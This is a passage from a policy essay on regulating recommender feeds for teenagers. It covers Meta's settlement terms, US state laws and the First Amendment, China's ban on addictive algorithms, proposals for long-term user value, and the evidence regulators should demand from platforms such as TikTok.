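| Daily limit | 2 hours, falling to 1 if rivals agree to similar terms | 2 hours |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m., widening to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. if rivals agree | Midnight to 6 a.m. |
| Feed | Option to choose a non-personalised one | Option to choose a non-personalised one |
| Guaranteed payment | $12 billion | $116.2 million |
| Further payment if others settle | About $5 billion | $183.8 million |

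Both companies will also prompt teenagers to pause after 15 minutes of continuous use. Meta will mute most notifications during school hours and at night, and only a parent can lift its time limit or night block.

The night block is probably the most useful of these terms, because it prevents use between midnight and 6 a.m. whatever the recommender has learned. The two-hour limit may affect fewer people than it appears to, because the teenagers in the TikTok experiment that Kentucky described already averaged less than two hours. The limit would still help the heaviest users if they didn't move to another app. Meta's limit combines time on Facebook and Instagram but does not count time on YouTube or TikTok.

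None of the terms in California's summary changes what Meta's recommender is trained to maximise. Teenagers can choose a non-personalised feed, but the experience with hidden likes suggests that few will. According to EPIC, an American privacy organisation, parents can make that feed the default and switch off autoplay, so children whose parents know about the settings may also benefit. Jennifer King of Stanford University said in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) that the agreement leaves endless scrolling in place. European officials said the Alabama settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own case.

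The arrangements for checking compliance are better. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that courts can enforce or modify the terms, most of which last ten years, and that the public will get summaries of the auditor's findings. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, expects the full reports to stay confidential, so outside researchers may be unable to check the conclusions.

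The money is less of a deterrent than the total makes it seem. Spread over ten years, $17.1 billion is about $1.7 billion a year, which is less than 1 percent of the $201 billion that Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states* gives as Meta's 2025 revenue. But the settlement doesn't end the lawsuits by individuals and school districts, which could cost Meta considerably more.

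### State laws and free speech

Several states have tried to regulate feeds by law. In 2024, New York and California passed laws that require a parent's consent before a platform gives a minor an "addictive feed".

These laws define an addictive feed by its personalisation, without reference to compulsive use. California's definition covers feeds that select posts based even partly on information provided by a user or otherwise associated with them, with exceptions such as specific requests. A feed that ranked videos by whether people would regret watching them would probably count as addictive, because predicting regret would require information about each person. The law would then treat this redesigned feed the same way as one that maximises viewing time.

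Platforms have challenged such laws under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let California enforce most of its law while one challenge continued, though it blocked a requirement to hide like counts by default. Meta (2025) then filed its own complaint, arguing that the restrictions stop it from curating posts for teenagers, and that the Supreme Court has recognised such compilations of other people's speech as protected expression.

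The Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) leaves room for both sides. The majority compared a platform's curation of its feed to a newspaper editor's choices, but said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond solely to user behaviour, without regard to independent content standards. A learned habit that nobody at the company chose looks closer to the output of such a feed than to an editorial decision. However, Meta applies its own content policies to its feeds, and people at the company decide which reactions the ranking rewards. Critics who call the ranking's weights a value judgement would find it hard to deny in court that they express any judgement.

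Rules about the interface, such as requiring a pause or an autoplay switch, may be easier to defend because they don't depend on what any post says. But removing a learned habit is more likely to require changing the algorithm's objective.

Settlements avoid the question of what governments can lawfully impose. Keller, a specialist in internet law, says they appear to be a way around the Constitution, since governments obtain by agreement what they could not lawfully impose. She adds that the people affected, including children, have no real opportunity to object. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids or a Digital Rights Risk?*, reports similar concerns from other observers. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, told Bansal and Hendrix that by asking a court to approve the terms, Meta had admitted that states can regulate design. That seems too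 strong, because a company may agree to a restriction to end an expensive trial and still argue that a law imposing it would be invalid.

### China's ban on inducing addiction

China has the most direct rule. Its regulations on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, prohibit companies from using models that induce addiction or excessive spending. Companies must review their algorithms regularly, and let people switch off personalised recommendations and delete the labels used to target them. Companies whose services can influence public opinion must also register details of their algorithms with the government.

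In principle, this rule applies to the algorithm's objective without specifying a design, so a company can't comply merely by moving a button. But it doesn't define addiction or set a measurable limit, and its maximum fine is 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). Companies have more to fear from the government's power to suspend parts of their service.

There is little public evidence about whether the ban on inducing addiction works. The sleep-reminder campaign that Luo and colleagues studied began two months after the ban took effect, and it backfired. This became clear only from a comparison with a control group, and the platform could not have learned it from the ban alone.

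China's regulations also give the state wide control over what algorithms promote, because they require platforms to spread "positive energy", a phrase for content the government approves of. A democracy could copy the ban on addictive models without that requirement, but it would have to define the harm more precisely.

### Long-term user value instead of a chronological feed

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, published Moehring and colleagues' guide *Better Feeds* partly as a model for legislation. The guide's central idea is that feeds should serve long-term user value (what people want for themselves when they think ahead), which compulsive use by definition does not serve.

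The guide proposes that platforms disclose which data their recommenders use, how much each signal counts, and how they measure long-term value. Minors would get a feed designed for long-term value by default, and everyone else could choose one. Platforms would also have to run the year-long holdouts described earlier, let an independent auditor check them, and publish the overall results.

The researchers oppose laws that would simply make feeds chronological. A chronological feed favors whoever posts most often, so spammers gain and newer posts soon displace good ones. An experiment by academic researchers and Meta around the 2020 American election gives some support to this position. People moved to chronological feeds spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, but they saw more posts from untrustworthy sources. It isn't clear how much of the reduction in time they had wanted.

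This is a reasonable argument against making chronological feeds compulsory for everyone, but a weaker one against offering them as an option. Someone who can't stop scrolling may prefer a duller feed, even if it contains spam. The EU already requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't use profiling.

These holdouts measure only the effect of a year's changes. If a feed caused an hour of unwanted use before the changes and still does, the measured difference will be zero. A regulator would therefore also need to measure the harm itself, for example by how much of their current use people would give up.

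### The case against design mandates

Compliance will cost companies money, and users may bear some of the cost. If Allcott and colleagues' estimate of unwanted use is right, an effective rule could remove nearly a third of a platform's advertising revenue. The platform might respond by showing more advertisements or charging for a subscription. These costs are a good reason to check whether a cheaper measure would work nearly as well, though they do little to justify preserving the unwanted use. Meta can also afford audits more easily than a small rival can, which is one argument for limiting the strictest duties to very large platforms.

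A rule that binds only one company can also lead its users to switch to a more compelling competitor. The contingent payments in the American settlements address this by giving states a reason to pursue the rest of the industry. Keller objects that Meta is in effect paying public officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors, and says she has found no precedent for this. A law covering all large platforms would address the same problem more openly.

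Age-based rules also require platforms to find out who is a minor, which can mean collecting more information from everyone. Adults may lose access if a system misclassifies them as children.

Meta's objection that the evidence of harm is weak is somewhat persuasive about mental illness, given the Manchester results, but less so about lost time, given the experiment by Allcott and colleagues. A legislator could reasonably act to reduce unwanted use without claiming that feeds cause depression. A mandate justified on mental health grounds should meet a higher standard of proof, especially if it restricts speech.

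Rules about specific features can go out of date quickly. A ban on autoplay would not stop a recommender that had learned to keep people watching past each break, and AI agents like YouTube's could find such workarounds faster than engineers do. The Digital Services Act partly avoids this problem by requiring companies to manage risks, whatever the design. But such a broad duty is slow to enforce. The TikTok investigation had been open for more than two and a half years before the Commission published its rabbit-hole findings.

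Dittmer wants binding standards that companies must prove they meet, so that regulators no longer have to start by disproving a company's own risk assessment. The proposed Digital Fairness Act takes a middle course. It would be supported by delegated acts (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*), which would let the Commission update details without passing a new law. This could keep the rules current, but companies would be less certain what they must build.

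### What evidence to demand before accepting a fix

The Commission may soon have to judge such evidence, because the Digital Services Act lets a company offer binding commitments to settle a case. TikTok's risk report for 2025 is a good example of the kind of evidence the Commission should not accept.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) reports that TikTok rated the risks from extended use, repeated exposure and similar problems as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. TikTok supported the lower rating by citing its removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main safeguard against repetition, dispersion, applies to videos that its rules allow. TikTok could remove every prohibited video and still show someone a long series of permitted ones on the same distressing subject. It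 also reported how many people used its tools, which doesn't show whether the tools helped.

The report does not state how often similar videos can still appear under dispersion. Even a ban on showing two similar videos in a row would allow every second video to be about dieting, or 100 in a session of 200. A regulator should ask how many such videos people receive in a day and in a week, with separate figures for those who receive the most.

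Before accepting a fix for compulsive use, it should ask for at least:

1. a stated limit on the harm, agreed before the test;
2. the signals and weights in the ranking before and after the change;
3. a randomised comparison showing the effect on unwanted use, including for minors and the heaviest users;
4. results after several rounds of retraining, with at least one measure the company didn't optimise for;
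5. enough access for an independent auditor to reproduce the results.

The second item shows whether the company changed its objective or only its settings. A company that says it now uses explicit preferences should be able to show that some compelling videos now rank below ones that people say they value. The approval should also expire after a fixed period unless the company repeats the test, because a recommender that passes this year may relearn the habit.

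Demanding randomised evidence has a drawback, because the control group goes without the remedy. Martin describes the case of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to an internal TikTok review reported by Bloomberg, he was in a control group of about 10 percent of users, from whom the company had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The case is a serious objection to running such tests without outside supervision, though it doesn't establish that the changes would have saved him.

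The control group was also far larger than most tests need. On an app with a billion users, 10 percent is 100 million people, many times what the earlier calculation required even for the heaviest 1 percent. A regulator could cap the control group's size and duration, keep minors and people at known risk out of it when a safeguard concerns self-harm, and require the company to give everyone the safeguard as soon as the results show a clear benefit.
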